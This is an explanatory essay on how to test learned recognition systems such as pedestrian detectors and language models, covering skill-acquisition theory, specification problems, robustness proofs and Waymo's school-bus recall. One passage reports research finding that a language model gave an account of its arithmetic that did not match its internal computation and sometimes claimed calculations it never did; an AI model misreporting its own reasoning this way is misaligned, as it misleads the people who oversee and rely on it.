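# Testing AI systems that recognise situations without explicit rules

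## What are these systems, and how is software normally tested?

Software testing means running a program under known conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For most programs, a document defines the correct behaviour. For example, tax law might exempt the first 10,000 of income and tax the rest at 20 per cent. A programmer writes that rule in code, and anyone who doubts the program's answer can calculate the tax by hand.

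Nobody wrote a rule for how a neural network in a car should tell a pedestrian from a poster of a pedestrian. Engineers trained the network on many labelled scenes, and its response to a new scene depends on how that scene resembles the old ones. Such systems can be very good, but they can also fail in ways that nobody thought to guard against. In 2018 a facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo seemed to catch Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, crossing against a red light. Tang (2018) reported that the camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus. The picture went up on a large street screen that shames jaywalkers, according to Li, in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

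The system identified the face correctly but misjudged the *context*, which here was a bus. Context means everything in a situation, apart from the item being judged, that affects or should affect the right response. We can call this kind of competence *similarity-based recognition*, which means responding to a situation based on its learned similarity to earlier cases, without applying stated rules.

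### Training from examples

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. An image goes in as numbers, and a label or an action comes out. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the answers. Engineers collect examples, attach the desired output to each, and run a procedure called gradient descent. At each step the procedure measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones (this figure is the loss, $L$) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

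$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \nabla_w L(w_s)$$

Here $w_s$ is the weights after $s$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. After enough steps, the outputs fit the examples, and they may fit new cases too. Nobody enters a definition of a pedestrian at any point.

Waymo (2021), which runs driverless taxis, described learned models in every major part of its driving software: perception, predicting what others on the road will do, and planning. A labelled dataset from Waymo illustrates the kind of examples such models learn from. Each point from the car's laser scanner has one of 23 labels, including separate ones for "Pedestrian" and "Sign". The dataset contains many examples of both but no description of how they differ.

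Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning network called the perceptron in the 1950s, was attracted to the method because he found it easier to build a system first and then investigate what it did. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, quotes his objection to the rival school, which wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He said that school assumed that specifying the desired behaviour was the easy part. A tester who receives a trained network today likewise has to investigate what it does after it has been built.

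### From rules to expertise

People also do many things well without being able to say how. Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the discomfort this causes back to Plato, who held that real knowledge must be expressible in explicit definitions that anyone could apply. By that standard, a cook who works by taste has no real knowledge of cooking. In a study for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued instead that beginners rely on rules, and that as people improve they depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete cases.

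*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) uses learning to drive to illustrate its five stages. The novice follows rules based on context-free features, which a person can recognise without any experience of the skill. One such rule is to shift to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. Following it on a hill or with a heavy load stalls the car. The advanced beginner has also learned to recognise the sound of a racing engine, which an instructor can point out but cannot reduce to a list of features. The competent driver notices too many things to attend to them all, and so chooses a plan that settles which of them matter. On an off-ramp, for example, the driver watches speed and ignores gears. The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve but still has to decide what to do. The expert lifts off the accelerator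 without having to decide.

The number and names of the stages have changed, but the overall progression has stayed the same. The 1980 version had no "advanced beginner" stage and ended in "mastery", while Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) count six stages in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*. In 1980 the Dreyfus brothers called the turning point "experience-based similarity recognition". It begins when the learner can recognise recurring patterns, such as a weak king's side in chess, and is complete when whole situations look alike or different at a glance.

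The evidence consists mostly of descriptions from interviews with pilots, flight manuals and reports from chess players. The brothers distrusted laboratory experiments, partly because people can behave differently when they are being tested. They cited research on judges who followed published guidelines when setting bail and passing sentence in a laboratory. In court, where researchers observed them unobtrusively, the judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. The brothers did run one small experiment, in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers read to him at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games. This is fair evidence that strong play doesn't require deliberate calculation, but it comes from one player and doesn't show what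 he was doing instead. Researchers also disagree about how widely the model applies. Rousse and Dreyfus hold that everyday and elite skills develop in the same way, and they name Montero and Ericsson as researchers who think otherwise.

### Four models of what an expert does

Neural networks had come back into favour by the early 1990s. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) asked which kind of machine, if any, could become an expert, and compared four accounts of expertise.

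On the *hidden theory* account, experts apply rules quickly and unconsciously. Expert systems relied on this assumption. Their makers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. The brothers conceded that nobody had proved the assumption false, but they found it implausible because experts are rarely aware of any such theory, respond too quickly and easily to be working through one, and outperform the programs built on this assumption.

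*Pure association* is the view that trial and error changes the brain directly, with no theory at any level. A plain neural network is the machine version. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine their values. Two networks can therefore agree on every training case but give completely different responses to new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either. The brothers illustrated this with a legend about a tank detector that had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Pure association also fails to explain why human experts, who have all seen different cases, tend to agree.

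On the *stored cases* account, which they connected with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, an expert remembers tens of thousands of separate situations, looks up the most similar ones and reuses what worked. This leaves open how similarity is measured and what happens when two similar cases call for opposite responses. Experts cannot answer these questions because they are not aware of consulting such a memory.

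The brothers held the remaining view, *association shaped by early rule learning*. In their view, students begin with roughly the same textbook theory, which leaves their brains in roughly similar states. Experience then changes those states until the theory is no longer recognisable in them, but the common starting point keeps different experts from generalising in wildly different ways. This suggested that a network should first acquire something like a beginner's concepts and only then train on masses of cases, but the brothers said that nobody knew how to do the first step.

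Some of this has dated. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) reports a common reply from practitioners, that Dreyfus attacked rules and modern networks do not use them. The paper itself maintains that networks handle context only as calculable closeness between points in a mathematical space. Whether or not that is right as philosophy, the worry about pure association is still a practical one, because a network may group cases differently from the way the people who train it would.

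### Likeness without a store of cases

The 1992 paper rejects the stored-case explanation for machines as well as for people. The brothers wrote that networks do not store experiences separately and retrieve them with a similarity measure. Instead, training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, and each example influences many of them. So "similarity-based" describes how such a system behaves, but not necessarily how it works.

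A later mathematical result complicates the denial. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that as the training steps become infinitely small, the trained network's output $y$ for a new input $x$ takes this form:

$$y = \sum_{i} a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

The sum runs over the training examples $x_i$. $K$ measures how similar the new input is to each example, $a_i$ is that example's weight in the sum, and $b$ is the network's output before training. A kernel machine stores examples and compares new inputs with them, so the network is equivalent to one, although its examples are blended together in its weights. The equivalence is loose because $a_i$ and $b$ vary with the input here, and how far it holds for larger training steps is an open question. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the weights during training would have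 moved the network's outputs for both in a similar way, even if a person would not find them similar.

A tester can also use behaviour alone to distinguish a system that has inferred a rule from one that compares new cases with past examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes such a test with coloured shapes. The learner sees examples in which colour determines whether an object is a "dax", plus one example showing that shape makes no difference. The tester then presents a new object that resembles one category in colour and the other in shape. A learner that has inferred the rule classifies the object by colour, as people typically do. A learner that relies on overall resemblance to past examples is equally likely to choose either category.

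People sometimes call this kind of competence unconscious. For a machine, the word means only that the basis for its response isn't stated anywhere in the code, the design documents or the training data. It doesn't imply anything about whether the machine has conscious experience.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no one can state the basis of a language model's judgements, even afterwards. On this argument, readable rules that described everything such a model does would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. This conclusion seems too strong, because the failure of expert systems shows that people did not manage to write adequate rules by hand, not that no adequate set exists. The weaker conclusion is enough for testing, because a tester needs the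 rules themselves and does not have them.

Asking the system for its rules does not reliably produce them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

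Current language models also reason in written steps before they answer. A reader can therefore check part of their competence line by line, but not the rest. Even the written steps may not reflect what the model did. Anthropic found internal evidence of the stated intermediate step when a model worked out the square root of 0.64. But when the model gave the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Many systems in use are mixtures of this sort, and a test that suits one part may reveal little about the other.

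### How testers check ordinary software

The tax program shows how software is normally tested. Testing starts with a *specification*, which states in advance what the system must do for every input it may meet. It should be "complete, precise, verifiable", according to a standard engineering definition. The tester takes individual requirements from the specification, such as the exemption for the first 10,000 of income.

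Each requirement is checked with *test cases*, which pair an input with an expected result. Incomes of 9,000 and 10,000 should both give a tax of 0, and an income of 15,000 should give a tax of 1,000. The 10,000 case tests the boundary, where programmers often make mistakes. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the output is right, which here is the tax rule plus some arithmetic.

*Coverage* is the share of the chosen requirements, or of the paths through the code, that the test cases exercise. The three incomes above cover both branches of the rule, below and above the exemption, but not a negative income or a blank field. Testing commonly ends when coverage reaches an agreed level and the cases pass. When a case fails, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the tests again.

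All of these steps have counterparts for learned systems. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) goes through them using a network that recognises traffic signs on German roads. The specification can name the task and the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and time of day. It cannot give the right output for every image, so a requirement is stated as a probability, for instance that the network detects stop signs correctly 91 per cent of the time. A test case is an image with a label, and the oracle is usually the person who attached the label.

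In the usual procedure, called a *held-out test*, engineers set aside some of the examples they gathered, train the network on the rest, and score it on the ones it has not seen. Coverage has no settled meaning for these systems. Engineers could list influences such as rain or a dirty lens and require images of each, but as Jöckel and colleagues note, teams often do not write this list, and snow-covered signs may then be missing without anyone noticing. Testing generally stops when the images run out. Engineers cannot trace a failure to a faulty line of code, so they train a new network instead. They also collect new test images, so that knowledge of the old ones cannot influence how the new network is built.

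Labels are not always available. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, observe that most test inputs for learned systems lack a reliable oracle. They also stress that the network is one component of a larger system, and that testing must continue when engineers integrate it with the other components and after it goes into use.

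Armed forces have long divided the work along similar lines, which they call *test and evaluation*. Testing produces the data, and evaluators judge what the data mean for a decision, such as whether to buy the system or deploy it. In developmental testing, engineers check during design and construction whether the system meets its technical requirements, often under controlled conditions on a range or in a laboratory. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system under realistic conditions, and evaluators ask whether a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission. Developmental testing relies on written requirements, much as the tax example does. An operational trial can reveal failures that no requirement mentions, such as the crew getting lost or firing at the wrong target.

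## Can anyone write a specification for recognition?

The stop-sign requirement from Jöckel and colleagues lets whoever labels the images decide what "correctly" means. This causes little trouble, because traffic law defines the shape and colour of a stop sign. No law defines what a pedestrian looks like, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* how an engineer could specify one.

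A sufficient condition picks out things that definitely belong to a category. One proposed for pedestrians is an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected and standing up. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is hidden behind something. A necessary condition rules things out. For example, a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall, but a dustbin also meets that condition. A complete specification needs conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does, and it is unclear what the full set would be. Even these two conditions hold only with high likelihood, since a shop mannequin can meet the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian.

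Adding more conditions runs into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. An engineer can easily write in formal logic that a pedestrian has two different legs connected to a torso. But the program receives a grid of numbers from a camera, so someone also has to specify "leg", which is no easier than specifying "pedestrian". A wire-frame model of the body partly avoids this problem, because a program can fit the frame to an image, but engineers still train such models partly on examples.

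### Categories without definitions

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he asked what all games have in common. Many have winners and opponents, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall has neither. He found only overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and walk that relatives share in different combinations, and he called this *family resemblance*.

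In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested the idea. She asked students how good an example of its category each item was, and they rated a chair as excellent furniture and a telephone as very poor furniture. With Carolyn Mervis, she also had people list the attributes of twenty items in each of six categories. Hardly any attribute applied to all twenty items in a category. The items people considered the best examples, or *prototypes*, shared the most attributes with the others.

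The ratings do not show that a category lacks a definition, because a category can have a definition and still have better and worse examples. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. The attribute lists are stronger evidence, but they include only the features people could name when asked, and people may also use features they cannot name.

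Context causes a separate difficulty. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian in one sentence, as a person in a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. By this definition, a cyclist becomes a pedestrian by getting off the bicycle, and someone on the pavement becomes one by stepping off the kerb. A wheelchair user counts only if a wheelchair is not a vehicle. Czarnecki and Salay call this room for interpretation conceptual uncertainty. It makes labellers disagree and leaves developers unsure which scenes to collect.

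Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that no operational design domain can describe every situation a car may have to handle. Engineers have to divide the world into relevant and irrelevant parts, but anything physically possible can happen, so any division will sometimes be wrong. Even on a motorway, a fairly simple environment, a cyclist may turn up illegally.

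### What a missing specification costs

ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in cars, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and check every stage of the design against the previous one. Its software part lists 83 methods and recommends them with varying strength across four levels of risk. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still apply if something were missing. They gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2, divided the weight of the usable methods by the total, and averaged the results over the four levels.

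| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here includes methods such as reading through the code. About half the recommended testing methods can still be used without a specification, compared with nearly all of them with one. The two rows also differ in whether people can interpret the implementation, but this hardly affects testing, since the row with a specification scores 0.97 even though its implementation cannot be interpreted. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation. The table has no row for that case, but its scores could not exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends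 each method, not how many faults the method finds, so losing half the methods does not necessarily make a system half as safe.

Salay and Czarnecki deny that the training set is a specification, even though it pairs inputs with the right outputs. The tax rule settles the tax on every income, including incomes nobody has thought of, but a million labelled images give the right output only for those images. Nothing guarantees that the images represent the road. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them, and road conditions may change after the engineers have collected it. A good fit to the training examples is also not independent evidence that the network is right.

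### The case that recognition can be specified

Ordinary specifications also use words that somebody has to interpret. Tax lawyers argue about what counts as income, but the programmer never has to settle the question, because a person has already decided and typed in a number. If a specification had to define its terms down to raw measurements, the tax rule would fail too. By the standard we accept for tax rules, "a person in a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle" is a good specification, and people can apply it to almost any photograph.

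Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build on roughly this idea. They treat the perception task as a function $T$ that gives the true description of any image, and the network as an approximation of it. Any difference between the two is a misperception, and engineers must specify which misperceptions are dangerous. Missing a distant vehicle may be harmless, but a car waiting to turn left can crash if it misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames in a row. The result is part of a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument establishes an upper limit on how often dangerous misperceptions cause crashes, without requiring a definition of what a vehicle looks like.

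Engineers can also replace a category that is hard to specify with an easier one. Salay and Czarnecki think that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. They propose requiring engineers to program a component, rather than train a network, whenever a programmed component can acceptably meet the safety requirement. The substitution fails when the car must identify which obstacle is a person, for instance because it cannot avoid hitting one of two.

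A complete specification of the right answers for images might exist. A digital image is a finite grid of numbers, each with finitely many possible values, so one could in principle list every possible image with the right answer beside it. For small colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, the list would have more than $10^{19{,}000}$ entries. Some entries would have no single right answer, because a mannequin and a person can produce the same image.

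This case refutes the claim that recognition is unspecifiable in principle. Rosch's experiments make a short list of defining features unlikely, but they do not rule out every other kind of specification. The case is less useful to a tester, though, because $T$ is only a symbol, and somebody has to look at a new image to find its value. A tester can calculate the expected result for the tax rule from the document alone, but with $T$, people remain the test oracle, and the engineers have specified only a tolerable rate of error. Nobody has written a usable document that gives the right answer for every camera image, and whether anyone could is still open.

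### Three kinds of partial specification

A *partial specification* states some of the properties a system's behaviour must have and leaves the rest open. Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write the strongest one they can. Unlike a training set, it covers every input in its scope, and engineers can use it to choose data, guide training and catch faults while the system is running.

**Required invariances.** An invariance is a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If $F$ is the classifier and $g$ is the change, then for every image $I$:

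$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

In Salay and Czarnecki's example, $g$ moves the whole picture one pixel to the right. It could also change the snow, lighting or season. The tester can check whether the classifier's answer changed without knowing the right answer, which is the basis of metamorphic testing. But a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" passes every such test. An invariance also needs a limit on the total change. Without one, the one-pixel example is false, because repeated shifts would eventually move the person out of the picture and the classifier would still have to report a pedestrian.

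**Reliability relative to human perception.** In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used an experiment to set how much image damage a classifier must tolerate. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. About 2,000 people then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. For each kind of alteration, the researchers looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, that point was a damage score of 0.84. The first requirement is that a classifier's accuracy must not drop before that point either. The second is that the classifier should keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, up to a separate limit, which for frost is 0.91.

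Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some failed narrowly. ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent accuracy under frost. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, fell from 99.56 to 95.67 per cent. The limits for one collection do not apply to another. On CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 for both requirements. The accuracy requirement only compares a classifier's results on altered pictures with its results on the originals. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a classifier passes because it gets a third of the pictures right in both cases.

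**Formal rules for planning.** The third approach is to specify what the car does once it knows what is around it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

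$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and must then brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or more. The front car brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$ at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the response time is one second, with $a = 2$, $b_{\text{rear}} = 4$ and $b_{\text{front}} = 8$ in metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 56.5 metres.

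The proof first shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. It then shows that a collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, so a rear car that responds properly each time this happens never hits the car in front. The guarantee fails if the front car reverses or brakes harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. Setting $b_{\text{front}}$ very high prevents the braking failure but makes the rear car drive too cautiously for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. A tester can derive cases from the formula just as from the tax rule. In the example, a gap of 57 metres is safe and a gap of 56 metres requires a response.

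But the formula requires as input whether there is a car ahead, how far away it is and how fast it is going. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this statistically. They want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in $10^9$ hours, which would take more than $10^9$ hours of driving data to show directly. They instead propose building three sensing systems on different technologies and using the majority result. If each system makes a dangerous error of a given type with probability at most $p$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$, the bound is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, and about $10^5$ hours of data are enough to test each system.

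The limit now depends on $c$. If the systems always failed together, $c$ would be 100,000 and the limit would be no better than $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (laser scanning), although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that in fog cameras tend to miss things while lidar tends to detect things that aren't there. This is plausible, but measuring how often the systems fail together would take most of the hours that the assumption was meant to save.

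### What a proof of robustness covers

Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer, which is a stronger guarantee than testing gives. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs. A typical problem consists of a network, one image $x_0$ and an allowed change $\epsilon$. The program has to prove that the network gives the right label to every image $x$ whose values all lie within $\epsilon$ of those in $x_0$, or find an exception.

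The winning program calculates upper and lower limits on what each layer of the network can produce from the allowed inputs. If the right label still has the highest score in the worst case, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose to tell, the program splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again.

One set of problems uses CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 colour values each, and lets every value move by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A single proof then covers up to about $10^{1465}$ versions of one photograph, far more than anyone could test, and they all look the same to a person. The proof does not apply to any other photograph, and the two networks in this set get about four photographs in ten wrong.

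Other problems are closer to driving. One uses a small object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the program must show that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object after any allowed change. Another uses an image classifier with 138 million weights. But when a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by much more than 1/255, so the proof does not cover the new image. To prove that a network detects pedestrians, someone would first have to write the missing specification, a numerical description of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

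Engineers can write more useful properties when the inputs already have a meaning. The contest includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write ten properties in terms of the flight situation. Another set of problems goes beyond tiny changes by using a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof then covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce, which may not match how people write.

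### Written specifications for language models

Developers of language models do write down how their models should behave, in long documents of principles, rules and examples. The grounding problem looks less serious here, because the document and the input are both in words. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how much such documents leave open. They had language models write requests that set two values against each other, such as following the user's instructions and doing what is best for the business. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

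Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The four companies also do not train their models on the same text, so the figures do not measure the gaps in any one document.

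A better comparison uses five OpenAI models, which are all meant to follow OpenAI's published Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 scenarios in which these models disagreed strongly, and had three language models decide by majority vote whether each answer complied with the document. All five answers passed in 17.9 per cent of the scenarios, which is the clearest measure of how often the text left the choice open. In one such case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

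All five answers failed in 5.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 1.1 per cent in a random sample of the forced-choice scenarios. Five very different answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable, so the higher failure rate suggests that some principles conflict. For example, under the document, models should assume good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous help, but some requests make it hard to do both.

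The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer provided it. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. A written specification therefore does not guarantee a reliable oracle.

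Some of these gaps exist only because nobody has filled them yet. The judges disagreed about whether an explanation of how banks assess loans needs a warning that it isn't professional advice, and one more sentence in the document could settle that. The instruction to take an objective point of view is harder to fix. Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both had broken the rule. A definition of "objective" would add new words that also need interpreting, as "pedestrian" led to "leg". The study tested one version of one document, so it shows what the writers had left unspecified but not whether they could ever specify it. Repeating it on later versions would show whether the gaps shrink as the document grows or new ones keep appearing.

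## What do test cases derived from rules miss?

When a written rule is clear, engineers can test a learned system against it, but they still have to choose which cases to run. A *rule-derived test case* is one whose input and expected result a tester works out from a written requirement. Testers have standard methods for keeping the number of cases small, but these methods depend on an assumption that holds for most ordinary programs and often fails for a network that recognises things.

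### From a requirement to a list of cases

One method divides the possible inputs into *equivalence classes*, which are groups that the program should treat alike. Suppose a city gives free bus travel to everyone aged 65 or over. Ages below 65 form one class and ages from 65 up form the other, so a tester might try only 40 and 80. *Boundary values* are the inputs at the edge of a class. If the programmer typed "over 65" by mistake, the program still gives the right answers for 40 and 80, and only a test at 65 exposes the error.

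Other faults appear only when two conditions occur together, for example when a passenger qualifies for both a pensioner's discount and a student's discount. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one case, which takes about 15 cases here. There is good evidence that this works for ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them, and none needed more than six.

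A tester could apply the same method to a car's object detector, with three kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three kinds of object. That makes 27 combinations, and nine cases cover every pair:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | pedestrian | cyclist | car |
| **Rain** | cyclist | car | pedestrian |
| **Snow** | car | pedestrian | cyclist |

Each object appears once in each kind of weather and once in each kind of light. The other 18 combinations, including a pedestrian on a clear night, have no test.

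### Why one scene cannot stand for its class

Choosing one case per class makes sense only if any two members of the class are equally good at exposing a given fault. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, calls this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. It holds in the bus-travel program because the same line of code handles ages 70 and 80, and a tester who doubts this can check by reading that line.

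Suppose that in the box for a pedestrian in rain at night, nine in ten pedestrians wear light clothes or stand near a street lamp, and the detector misses 1 per cent of them. The rest wear dark coats and hold umbrellas, and it misses 30 per cent of those. Overall it misses 3.9 per cent, so a single scene chosen at random would pass about 96 times in 100. The tester would then mark the box as covered without learning how well the detector finds people in dark coats with umbrellas.

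A tester could divide the box further, by clothing and umbrellas, but each new two-way distinction doubles the number of boxes, and ten such distinctions would turn 27 boxes into 27,648. The tester also cannot know when to stop, because the network may group scenes by features that nobody thought to list. Wiesbrock would keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each box. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the boxes as small as they can.

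Pairwise testing works for ordinary software because a typical fault is in code that reads only a few variables. In a neural network, however, nearly every part of the image can affect the answer, so a failure may depend on many conditions at once. A detector that finds pedestrians in rain at night and in snow at dusk could still miss them on a clear night.

The share of cases that a system passes can also mislead, because combinatorial methods choose cases without regard to how often they occur. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier gets 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. An even split would give 90 per cent, which is close only because the real ratio is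 nearly even. Pedestrians in snow at dusk are much rarer than cars on a clear day, so the pass rate on the nine-case grid could be much further from the system's accuracy in real use. Wiesbrock proposes drawing cases in proportion to how often they occur.

### Why engineers cannot repair a failure like a bug

When the bus-travel program fails at age 65, a programmer fixes it for every 65-year-old by changing "over" to "at least". The change affects nobody else, and anyone can see why.

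Engineers who retrain a network because it mistook a cat for a dog cannot limit the change to that picture, since the same weights affect its answers to other pictures. The network may now recognise this cat and still get similar cats wrong. It may also misclassify a dog it used to recognise. Wiesbrock concludes that ordinary bug fixing is impossible for these systems, and that a single failure does not show that a system is defective, since one mistake in 10,000 may be acceptable.

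This is true of the network but overstated for a whole product. Engineers can put a hand-written rule around the network, change the code that uses its output, or stop using the network in certain conditions. A single failure can also be the first sign of a frequent problem, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis around school buses.

### The school buses in Austin

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver who approaches a stopped school bus from either direction to stop if the bus is showing its visual signals. The driver may go on only when the bus moves, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signals go off. Drivers do not have to stop for a bus on the other roadway of a divided road. The rule is clear enough that a tester could quickly derive cases from it, with the bus ahead or oncoming, the lights on or off, and the road divided or undivided, and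 could use the moment the lights go off as a boundary value.

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

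NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media coverage of an incident in Atlanta. According to the agency in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo said, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, that the bus partly blocked a driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. The legal duty to stop depends on whether the lights are on, but the car can respond only to what its sensors pick up. A test case that begins "given a bus with flashing lights" assumes the car has already recognised the lights.

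Waymo's engineers identified the faulty behaviour in October. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. At that point it knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

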